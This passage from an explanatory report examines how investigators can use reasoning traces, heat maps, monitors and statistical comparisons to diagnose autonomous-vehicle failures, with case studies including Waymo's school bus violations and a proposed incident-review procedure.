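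A model may have seen a pedestrian even if its trace leaves her out, because one sentence can mention only a few things. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 named a pedestrian standing or walking in its lane in about 76% of cases at more than 20 metres and 86% at less than 10. Yet it stopped for the pedestrian in every unedited run of their obstacle test. As it approached a stopped car in the next lane, its rate of mentioning the car fell from 99% to 72%, apparently because the car no longer mattered to its route.

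*CausalDriveBench* gives another reason to doubt that a trace mentions the things that mattered. It tested models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for random guessing. Format may explain part of the gap, because unreadable answers counted as wrong and NVIDIA trained the model to drive rather than take tests. But according to the paper, Alpamayo 1.5 was built on a general-purpose model that scored 71%, so the driving training seems to have made the model worse at such questions.

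### Checking the text against the path

Written reasoning can reveal a problem when it disagrees with the planned path, even if it didn't cause that path. If the model writes "stop" but plans to drive on, at least one of its outputs is probably wrong. Yu and colleagues built monitors that check for such contradictions.

The researchers removed the 50 traces that people had judged unreliable. The annotators found that 26 of the remaining 100 didn't match the planned path. The monitors gave each trace and path to another AI model, which scored the match from 1 to 5 and raised an alarm at 1 or 2. In one version, the model received the path's coordinates, speeds and accelerations, and in the other it also received the path's position relative to the lane.

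With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the results were:

| Information given to the judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Path data only | 18 | 15 |
| Path data and lane position | 21 | 4 |

Lane data help in checking whether a trace matches the car's path when the road bends. In one example, the instruction in the trace was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and within it the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left, which matched the trace.

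This also casts doubt on one of the more striking results from Manalu and colleagues. They selected traces that stated a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. They don't describe correcting for curves, so some of the mismatches may have been small nudges on curved roads.

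AutoVLA's path matched the direction given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset, but the path responded only weakly when Manalu and colleagues changed the text's meaning. ORION's text also agreed well with its driving in the simulator, although the text's meaning had no effect on the driving. Agreement between text and path is therefore no evidence that the text caused the path.

A mismatch between the written reasoning and the path is still a useful warning. In the study by Yu and colleagues, annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the monitors with lane data flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge.

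The numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the main set. People also had to remove unreliable traces before the monitors ran, which a fleet couldn't do at scale. Without that step, the monitors would count a path that sensibly ignores an imaginary obstacle as a mismatch, and a phantom stop for that obstacle as a match.

An investigation can use a judge that is too slow to run while the car is driving. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per check, while the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. A company could run a slower and more accurate judge overnight on stored drives.

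Traces could also help decide which moments to keep. Cercola and colleagues treated any trace that called for slowing or stopping as a sign of a hazard. This caught 55% of hazards, compared with 71% for a detector that used the model's image data, and the two together caught 87%. False flags rose from 11% with the detector alone to 18% with both. With a better detector, adding the traces raised the share of hazards caught by less than one percentage point and the rate of false flags by almost 17 points. A fleet operator should measure what its traces add before relying on them as a trigger.

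Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using changes in a driving model's written reasoning as a warning of bad sensor data. Across all eight kinds of degradation, the text changed in 65% of the cases where the path deviated by more than their threshold, and it gave false alarms in 10% of the other cases. But their method compares each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car driving through fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but haven't tested this yet.

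### Training the text and the path to agree

During training, developers can reward a model when its driving path matches its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo-R1 includes such rewards. But the two groups that edited the released R1 model's reasoning text say the model was trained without them, and treat Alpamayo 1.5 as the version that had them.

On that reading, the training seems to have strengthened the influence of the text. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in R1 than in 1.5. In the tests by Manalu and colleagues, a decision from another scene moved R1's path by 0.07 metres and 1.5's by 0.48 metres. But Nguyen and colleagues say that 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the rewards may not explain all of the difference. Agreement between the stated direction and the driven one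 was no better in 1.5 (46%) than in R1 (49%).

Better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations either. Yu and colleagues cite Foutter and colleagues' human evaluation of Alpamayo models. In that evaluation, further training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues have since tried rewarding faithful reasoning directly, using a second model trained to judge it.

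A closer link between the text and the car's path also adds a risk, because a mistake in the text can then cause a crash. Alpamayo 1.5, the model whose text had the most influence, was driving the simulated car that hit pedestrians after processing text that described the road as clear. A developer may reasonably prefer a model whose driving is unaffected by mistakes in its text, but that text is then less useful to an investigator.

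### Testing the trace from an incident

An engineer can test a reasoning trace with the same kind of replay used to test a heat map. The engineer first reinserts the original text and confirms that the model produces the logged path again, then inserts a paraphrase to see how much wording alone changes the path.

An engineer can make two further edits to separate the influence of the text from that of the object it names. The first changes the stated reason and decision but keeps the images. The second removes the object from the images but keeps the original text, so that the model can't write a new explanation.

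| Effect of changing only the text | Effect of removing only the object | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Path changes | Path stays | The object affected the path mainly through the text, if at all |
| Path stays | Path changes | The object affected the path without the text |
| Path changes | Path changes | Both the text and the images contributed |
| Path stays | Path stays | Something else determined the path, perhaps the car's earlier speed |

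As with edited images, the engineer should repeat each run with several seeds and more than one version of the edit. If the path stays the same after both edits, the engineer should next change the motion history, which had the largest effect on braking in the tests by Cercola and colleagues.

Until somebody has run such a test, investigators can report that the model wrote "Stop for the pedestrian" 0.3 seconds before the car braked, but not that the car braked because it detected a pedestrian.

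## How can records separate an isolated failure from a systematic gap?

An explanation record covers one failure, so it can suggest a cause but can't show how often that cause leads to failure. Engineers need to collect other scenes with the same suspected cause, including those the system handled correctly, and compare their failure rate with that of scenes without it. A clearly higher rate points to a systematic gap. If a company mistakes such a gap for an isolated failure, the same weakness remains in every car that runs the software.

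### From one incident to a class of scenes

Even if a replay shows that the parked van beside the pedestrian in the dark coat contributed to the detector missing her at dusk, the failure may be isolated. The detector may have recognized hundreds of other people beside vans and missed her only because of an unusual combination of coat, light and angle.

The engineers could continue as follows:

1. Write down the suspected condition in enough detail for somebody else to apply it, such as "pedestrian in dark clothes, less than a metre from a dark parked vehicle, in the half hour after sunset".
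2. Search the stored recordings for every scene that fits, whether or not the detector found the pedestrian.
3. Have people check the scenes and count the misses.
4. Compare the miss rate with the rate in scenes that lack only the suspected condition, such as pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk with no vehicle behind them.
5. Replay the incident with variations, such as a white van, a lighter coat or a gap of two metres, to find out where the weakness begins and ends.

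If engineers search the detector's own output for pedestrians next to vans, they exclude the pedestrians it missed. To find those, they need labels from people, a larger model, or later frames in which the detector found the person.

How broadly the condition is worded matters too. Suppose the detector misses 1.5% of pedestrians beside dark vans and 0.1% of those beside other parked vehicles. Two hundred scenes with dark vans would contain about three misses. If the engineers searched for all parked vehicles and found another 1,800 scenes, they would expect 4.8 misses in 2,000, or 0.24%, and could easily overlook the problem. However, a very narrow condition may match only the incident itself.

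The comparison has to include scenes that went well because a feature that appears in most failures may simply be common. These invented figures cover 10,000 recorded pedestrians:

| Background | Missed | Detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark vehicle | 12 | 7,988 | 0.15% |
| No dark vehicle | 8 | 1,992 | 0.40% |

The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in front of dark vehicles than elsewhere, but 12 of the 20 pedestrians it missed had a dark vehicle behind them. An engineer who looked only at the misses would probably blame dark vehicles.

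Some failures recur under conditions that no camera image shows. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs or replaces the part, from transient and intermittent ones. Electromagnetic interference that flips a bit in the sensor data causes a transient fault, while a loose lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures causes an intermittent one. The loose connection would affect one car in many kinds of scene, so a search for similar streets wouldn't find the pattern. Engineers should therefore also compare failures by vehicle, software version and temperature.

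Replaying the stored frames can help identify hardware faults. If the frames produce a normal score on the same model version, the error may have arisen in the car's computer. But if the sensor data were already corrupt when the car stored them, the replay will reproduce the failure and make it look like a weakness of the model.

### Grouping failures by explanation

A large fleet may collect thousands of phantom stops, far more than engineers can investigate one by one. Explanation records let engineers sort the stops by apparent cause and decide which groups to test. They might group false alarms whose heat maps highlight similar things. They can usefully label missed detections by the step at which the detector lost the object.

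The best-known method for grouping heat maps is spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The method works in four steps:

1. Make a heat map for every image of one class.
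2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few links to the rest.

The last step uses a matrix called the Laplacian:

L = D − W

W holds the similarity between each pair of maps, and D holds, on its diagonal, each map's total similarity to all the others. The number of completely separate groups equals the number of zero eigenvalues of the matrix. For example, if there are four maps, with a similarity of 1 between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, and 0 between all other pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

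Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to group an image classifier's explanation maps for photographs of horses. In some groups the classifier relied on the horse and rider or on hurdles, but in others on a source tag printed near the edge of the picture. Many of the horse photographs carried this tag, so the classifier could often give the right answer without recognising a horse. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

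Street scenes are harder to group. The tags appeared in much the same place in each picture, so their maps lined up, but a reflection can appear anywhere on the road. The method might separate two nearly identical phantom pedestrians because one was on the left and the other on the right. Engineers could first crop the area around each false box and scale the crops to the same size. Cropping would hide the fixed position that reveals a water drop on the lens, so it makes sense to run the analysis both with and without it. The groups also depend on the quality of the maps. If the maps merely trace edges, the method will group streets that look alike.

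Engineers can also search for weak subgroups without heat maps. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used a model trained on images and text to convert each example into a list of numbers, so that examples with similar content have similar numbers. Their program looks for clusters of examples with similar content and similar errors, then proposes a description of each cluster in words. In 1,235 tests on ordinary photographs, medical images and time series, each with a known weak subgroup, it identified the subgroup 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. Engineers who used such a tool on a fleet's records would have to assume that it had missed many weak subgroups.

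Salvi and colleagues' driving monitor also described risky conditions in words, but it detected none of the hazardous misses in their test. Even with a clear description of a subgroup, investigators therefore still need to measure its failure rate.

Kolb (2025) wrote the master's thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving* at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with advisers from the Fraunhofer research organisation and Porsche. He made heat maps of an object detector and used Google's language model Gemini to identify the features they highlighted. He then counted how often each feature occurred in the maps for erroneous and for correct detections, across five types of error, and treated features with significantly different counts as suspected causes of the errors.

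As an example, Kolb examined the suspected causes of one error type by hand and found a concrete cause. He sensibly concludes that the heat maps narrowed the search but couldn't establish on their own whether or how a feature caused the errors. Because he followed up only one error type, the thesis doesn't show how often suspected causes turn out to be real.

Naming the features has an advantage over clustering the maps directly, because a reflection can have the same name wherever it appears in the image. But naming also adds a source of error, since Gemini may name a whole car when the map highlights only the shadow beneath it. Comparing many features will also turn up some differences by chance.

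Kolb also tried training a second model to predict when the detector would fail, and making heat maps of that model instead. The second model had too few errors of each type to learn from, so it memorised its examples without learning what the errors had in common. The direct method still worked with few errors, although its results were more reliable with more errors. A commercial fleet has far more recordings, but would probably have the same difficulty with the rare errors that matter most.

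### How many failures amount to a gap?

Suppose the detector normally misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The engineers retrieve 200 independent scenes like the one at dusk, not counting the original incident, and find three misses. The miss rate is 1.5%, fifteen times the normal rate, but with only three misses, this could be bad luck.

When failures are rare and independent, their number roughly follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k misses is:

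P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the expected number of misses, which is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If these scenes were no harder than others, the probabilities would be:

| Misses in 200 scenes | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.016 |
| 3 or more | 0.00115 |

Chance alone would produce three or more misses about once in 870 such searches. That would be convincing if the engineers had tested only this condition.

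But suppose they had searched 50 types of scene, including tunnels, crossings and wet roads, and this was the most striking result. Even if the detector had no gap, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 5.6%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of searches, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The result of 0.00115 narrowly misses this threshold. The engineers should still suspect a gap, but they need fresh data to confirm it.

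The engineers test only one condition on the fresh data, so the 5% threshold applies again. Two misses in another 200 scenes would meet it, because 200 ordinary scenes would produce two or more only 1.8% of the time. A single miss would not be enough, because ordinary scenes would produce at least one 18% of the time. If the condition's true miss rate is 1.5%, 200 fresh scenes have an 80% chance of containing at least two misses. With 400 scenes, the engineers would need three misses and would have a 94% chance of finding them.

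The count has to exclude the original incident because the engineers chose the condition because of that miss, so it would be a miss whatever the true miss rate. If it had been one of the three, only two misses in 199 scenes would have counted as evidence, and chance produces that result about fifteen times as often as three in 200.

The scenes also have to be independent. Two hundred frames of the same pedestrian count as one scene, and three misses in neighbouring frames count as one failure. Records from ten cars passing the same badly lit corner are weaker evidence about dusk in general than records from ten different corners.

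Calling a failure isolated takes even more data. Suppose the engineers run 300 replays with different people, vans and streets, and the detector finds everyone. If its true miss rate in such scenes were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the replays rule out miss rates above about 1%, which is still ten times the normal rate. To rule out anything above 1 in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 successes. Replays that vary a single recording are weaker evidence, because they share its street, camera and weather. A report that calls a failure isolated should state the highest miss rate consistent with the evidence.

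### Two cars and one towed pickup

Even a few failures in a rare scene can reveal a systematic gap. In February 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software because two of its cars had hit the same pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other. According to Waymo, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The software mispredicted the pickup's movement because of this unusual orientation.

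The two collisions involved the same pickup on the same tow, so they provide little more evidence of how often the failure happens than one collision would. But the second was close to a replay of the first on a real road, and it made a random hardware fault in the first car an unlikely explanation, because a separate car with the same software had failed in the same way.

Waymo would have had to wait a long time to collect 200 recordings of pickups being towed backwards at an angle. But once engineers know what caused the failure, they can simulate variations of the scene with other angles, other vehicles and trailers that have swung out sideways. If the prediction fails across these variations, the gap is systematic, even though cars rarely encounter such scenes.

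### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses was more common and has been harder to explain. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car in Atlanta that had stopped for a bus, then driven around the front of the bus and along its left side while pupils were getting off.

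The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that NHTSA had one incident but inferred that similar ones had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. That was a good reason to look for more cases, though mileage only shows how many opportunities the cars had to fail. In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to identify the scope of the problem and any similar incidents.

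Waymo's engineers found one cause by comparing rates, as the company describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that manufacturers file with NHTSA for a recall. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo's own monitoring detected the event. In October, engineers examined why Waymo's cars were passing school buses more often and traced a fault to the software release of 20 August.

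The fault came from an unexpected interaction between two pieces of software. One was a long-standing Waymo feature that kept its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was a change in the August release to how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car that was correctly waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car moved off.

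A record of why the planner moved off on 22 September might have pointed to this feature straight away, but it couldn't have shown that the same thing was happening across the fleet. The engineers could see that from the rise in the rate, with the earlier software release as a comparison.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It attributed 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

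The fault can't explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted six in Atlanta since May, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo linked a total of 12 citations to the fault. Not every incident leads to a citation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference was a reason to look for further causes.

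The incidents continued after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions another incident on 14 January. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

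A test of that size could easily have missed the problem. If a car failed on one approach in 500, for example, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 100 test approaches. The car park also lacked the traffic and side streets that might have contributed to the failures on the road.

### Did the software fix fail?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved their school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the software update. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix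 failed. The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Knowing that "most" incidents came after the update is weak evidence without their dates. The update was completed about 13 weeks after the August release, and the query was run about 51 weeks after that. Suppose 16 of 40 incidents happened before the update was complete and 24 after. If the later 24 were spread over the whole 51 weeks, the rate fell from about 1.3 a week to 0.5.

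Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If all 24 later incidents happened by the beginning of that month, they fall within 15 weeks, and the rate rose to 1.6 a week. The same totals could therefore mean that the fix helped considerably or not at all. Weekly rates also don't account for school holidays or changes in how much the cars drove.

A better measure would be the number of failures per encounter with a stopped bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who wrote in January that its cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". This is too vague to be much use, because an encounter may include following a moving bus. At 2,000 encounters a week, the five dated Austin incidents from the eight weeks after the update would amount to one failure in 3,200 encounters. If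 only a tenth of those encounters involved a stopped bus with its signals on, the rate would be one in 320. Both rates are too low, because they divide one city's incidents by encounters across the country.

The school district can't supply a count of the cars that waited properly for its buses. All 519 buses have cameras, but software selects only apparent violations from the footage, and the camera company's staff and then the police narrow these down further. The most important comparison is between Waymo's failures and its successes, and an outside investigator has to ask the company for it because Waymo has recordings of both.

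Without a common measure, it is also hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, and Waymo received 24 of them, about a third of one percent. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars drove better, because human drivers may have encountered stopped buses far more often.

An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. Waymo's cars can reasonably be compared with one of those people, because they all run the same software, and together they received 24 citations. Those citations show that the failures weren't isolated, but they don't prove that the software was worse than a person on any single approach to a bus, because it meets many more buses than any person does.

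### The wrong answer in Austin

The incident of 12 January 2026 seems to have had a different cause from the fault behind Waymo's earlier recall, although the two look similar. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus had stopped on a clear, dry morning to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

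The software then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

This case and the recalled fault would have the same entry in a list of violations: "stopped, then passed the bus". But the recalled software moved off because it classified the car as being in the way, while here the car moved after a person gave it wrong information. Waymo's update could have worked perfectly without preventing this incident.

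The worker's mistake may not be the only cause. The software requested the worker's help, which suggests that it hadn't recognised the signals with enough confidence. The worker may have had a poor image, or other vehicles may have blocked the view. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't determined a probable cause.

Other Austin incidents may belong in another group. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but didn't fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Waymo said it was reviewing data it had collected with the district on different bus light patterns. The company may have suspected that its software sometimes failed to recognise the lights.

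A good record could distinguish these possibilities:

| Possible cause | What the record would show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The planner classes the waiting car as an obstruction | Signals recognised; the feature for priority vehicles starts the movement | Give waiting for the bus priority over clearing its path |
| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | Question, images sent, answer, then movement | Better images or training, or a second check before the car moves |
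| The detector doesn't recognise the lights or stop arm | Low scores for the signals throughout | More training images of buses with different lights |
| Passing traffic hides the signals | Scores fall when another vehicle blocks the view | Keep the last known state until the bus has clearly finished |

In the remote worker's case, the record has to include the images the worker saw as well as the answer. Without those images, nobody can tell whether the worker overlooked the signals or couldn't have seen them, and a heat map of the detector would not help.

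Nascimento and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce similar errors in what a car perceives. The same fault can also produce different behaviour. The recalled fault made some cars stop completely and then move off, while the car on 22 September only slowed down. Sorting these events by outcome would separate cases with the same cause and group them with others that need a different repair.

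Sorting by outcome also makes it hard to judge a fix. Suppose that of 24 violations, 12 come from the planner, 6 from remote workers and 6 from unrecognised lights. An update that fully fixes the planner's fault would leave 12 violations over a similar period, and the company would appear to have solved half of one problem. If engineers had grouped the cases by cause, they would see that the planner no longer causes violations and that the update did nothing for the other two groups.

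## How should an incident review use explanation records?

Investigators should open the explanation record only after they have secured the data, worked out what was really on the road and found which part of the system failed. The explanation only suggests a cause, which they have to test.

Most of the framework comes from two publications. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, adapt methods from air and rail investigations to robots that work among people, including automated vehicles. They organise an investigation around what happened, why, and what has to change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe how to collect and preserve evidence after an AI incident. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, also requires monitoring of vehicles in use. None of these sources specifies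 when to open a stored explanation, so parts of the procedure below are proposals.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the data and the exact model version | Published: Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for AI systems in general |
| 2. Establish what was in the scene, with the explanation still closed | Partly published: Winfield and colleagues want testimony corroborated; keeping the explanation closed is a proposal |
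| 3. Locate the stage that failed | Proposal, modelled on the Tempe investigation |
| 4. Open the explanation and write down rival causes | Proposal |
| 5. Test the causes | Published as a principle by Winfield and colleagues; the replay methods come from research |
| 6. Search for similar cases | Partly published: ISO 21448 requires field monitoring |
| 7. Grade the finding | Partly published: Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade claims by access |
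| 8. Decide on action and on what would reopen the case | Partly published: action is standard practice; reopening conditions are a proposal |

### What the voluntary standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. ISO (2022) calls the weakness behind such a hazard a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstances that expose it a "triggering condition". If a reflection caused the wet-road false alarm, the reflection was the triggering condition and the detector's response to it was the insufficiency. The 2022 edition added a clause requiring manufacturers to define a field monitoring process for vehicles already in customers' hands (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). Problems found this way go back into the safety process (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is a companion specification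 for AI in road vehicles.

Like the pending UN regulation, UL 4600 is built around a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the standard has also covered autonomous trucks since March 2023. Companies track safety performance indicators to check whether the safety case still holds on the road. One indicator might be how often a vehicle stops hard with nothing in the way, per 1,000 kilometres. When an indicator gets worse, the company is supposed to find and fix the root cause. The Robot Report lists incident response and data storage among the standard's topics, and notes that UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety.

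IEEE 7001 goes further towards explanations. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the draft's levels of transparency for accident investigators, in a shortened version for robots:

| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
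| 3 | The same in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The IEEE approved the final standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says the standard was motivated by recorders in driverless cars that had shown what went wrong but not why. Level 4 would only partly solve this, because an entry such as "pedestrian ahead" would meet the requirement without explaining why the detector had reported a pedestrian. The same is true of the "reason" field in the EU rules.

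Winfield and Jirotka proposed the "ethical black box" in 2017 as a flight recorder for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that it will reveal "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The robot discussed there has a separate module for ethical reasoning, and the box would record that module's internal states, so the prediction is plausible in that case. It is much too optimistic for a neural network, whose internal states are millions of numbers that somebody still has to interpret.

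*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The only required contents of an operational record are the robot's clock time and a checksum. The fields for sensors, movements, and decisions and their reasons are all optional. A robot could therefore comply with the draft while recording almost nothing an investigator could use.

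No clause heading in ISO 21448 refers to explanations, and neither does any UL 4600 topic that The Robot Report lists. A manufacturer could use explanation records to find causes, as both standards require, but would have to decide for itself how far to trust them.

### Why the explanation should stay closed at first

In their account of IEEE P7001, Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. They warn that explanations may add to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. The group that drafted the standard also debated whether a log should contain explanations at all, because the system's interpretations could introduce errors.

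This is weak evidence for a rule about accident investigators. The user studies of CW-Net don't strengthen it, because they didn't test whether people could recognise a misleading explanation.

The rule has little downside, though, so it doesn't need strong evidence. Investigators can open the heat map a few days later, but once they have seen it, they can no longer judge the video without it. An engineer outside the review team can make and store the map. If the rest of the fleet may be in danger, that engineer can also use it immediately to help decide whether to restrict the cars, without showing it to the reviewers.

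Reviewers should each write down what they think caused the alert, and how sure they are, before they open the map. The company could later use these notes to check how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the map, and whether the tests then proved them right. That would be better evidence on bias than anything available now.

### Preserving the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. They rank nine kinds, from processor memory to training data. Their running example is a financial assistant built on a language model, so the list includes things that a detector lacks, such as a store of documents to search. Adapted to the wet-road car, it might look like this:

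| Evidence, most volatile first | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Intermediate values in the detector, including rejected candidates | The next frame overwrites them |
| Frames as the detector received them, after cropping and resizing | They disappear unless the car saves them |
| Current state of the tracker and planner | It disappears when the computer shuts down |
| Log of detections, tracks and braking requests | Newer entries eventually replace it |
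| The detector's learned weights | An update replaces them on the car; the developer may keep a copy |
| Training images | They stay with the developer |

Investigators can collect the evidence in the first three rows only if the manufacturer set the car to save it before the event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that lasts longest, such as model weights and training data, is often the most useful for finding a cause, but it usually stays with the developer, where whoever was harmed can't get it.

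Suppose the wet-road car automatically saved its frames from the seven seconds before and after the braking request, together with the detector's candidates. The operator takes the car out of service that evening and blocks software updates. Recorders have limited space, so further driving could overwrite records. According to Winfield and colleagues' framework for robot accidents, a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The ethical black box would also overwrite its oldest records when full.

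A technician then copies the data and computes a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one pixel would produce a different string. Anyone who later repeats the calculation and gets the same hash knows that the file hasn't changed since. The hash can't show whether the file was changed before the technician computed it, so if a company waits three days to compute it, the hash can't rule out changes made during that time.

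The black box draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record. It would reveal accidental damage, but someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum. A cryptographic hash stored next to the file has the same problem. The technician should therefore sign the hashes or send a copy to somebody outside the company the same day.

The custody record lists everyone who has handled the evidence. For the wet-road incident, an entry might read: "14 March, 21:40. Recorder copied by R. Okafor at the depot; 212 files; hashes sent to the insurer at 21:55." Each later transfer gets its own entry.

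Proving which model version ran is harder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the model, settings and other conditions that produced it. A log entry such as "detector 8.3" isn't enough, because a developer could reuse the label for a slightly different build. A car could instead compute a hash of the detector's weights and settings each time it starts, sign the hash with a key held in protected hardware, and write it to the log.

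The wet-road car recorded a hash of its detector, and it matches the developer's archived copy. The archived detector also reproduces the logged scores on the saved frames. Both checks are useful because a different version could produce the same scores on this street, and a matching hash wouldn't reveal that someone had prepared the frames incorrectly.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it across a collection of real investigations. Their advice on hashing and custody is much safer to rely on than that description suggests, because it comes from ordinary digital forensics. The least tested parts are those for investigators who can't access the model.

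### What was on the road, and which part failed

The reviewers now have the video and the log but not the heat map. A passenger remembers someone stepping back from the kerb. If she is right, the alert may not have been false.

In their framework, Winfield and colleagues treat testimony as useful but unreliable, and recommend corroborating any causal claim based on it with physical evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later rehearsal of this kind of investigation. Volunteers acted out an accident, and others interviewed the witnesses and compared their statements with data from an ethical black box.

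In the wet-road case, two reviewers separately mark every person they can find in the car's video, and neither finds anyone near the lane. Because video can miss what people at the scene could see, as in Tempe, the reviewers also visit the street on another rainy evening and ask the shop for its security footage. The shop camera's clock is 40 seconds fast, so they align the recordings by the moment the car's brake lights come on. The footage shows the bollard and an empty pavement. They conclude that the passenger probably saw the bollard, and they record her statement and why they rejected it.

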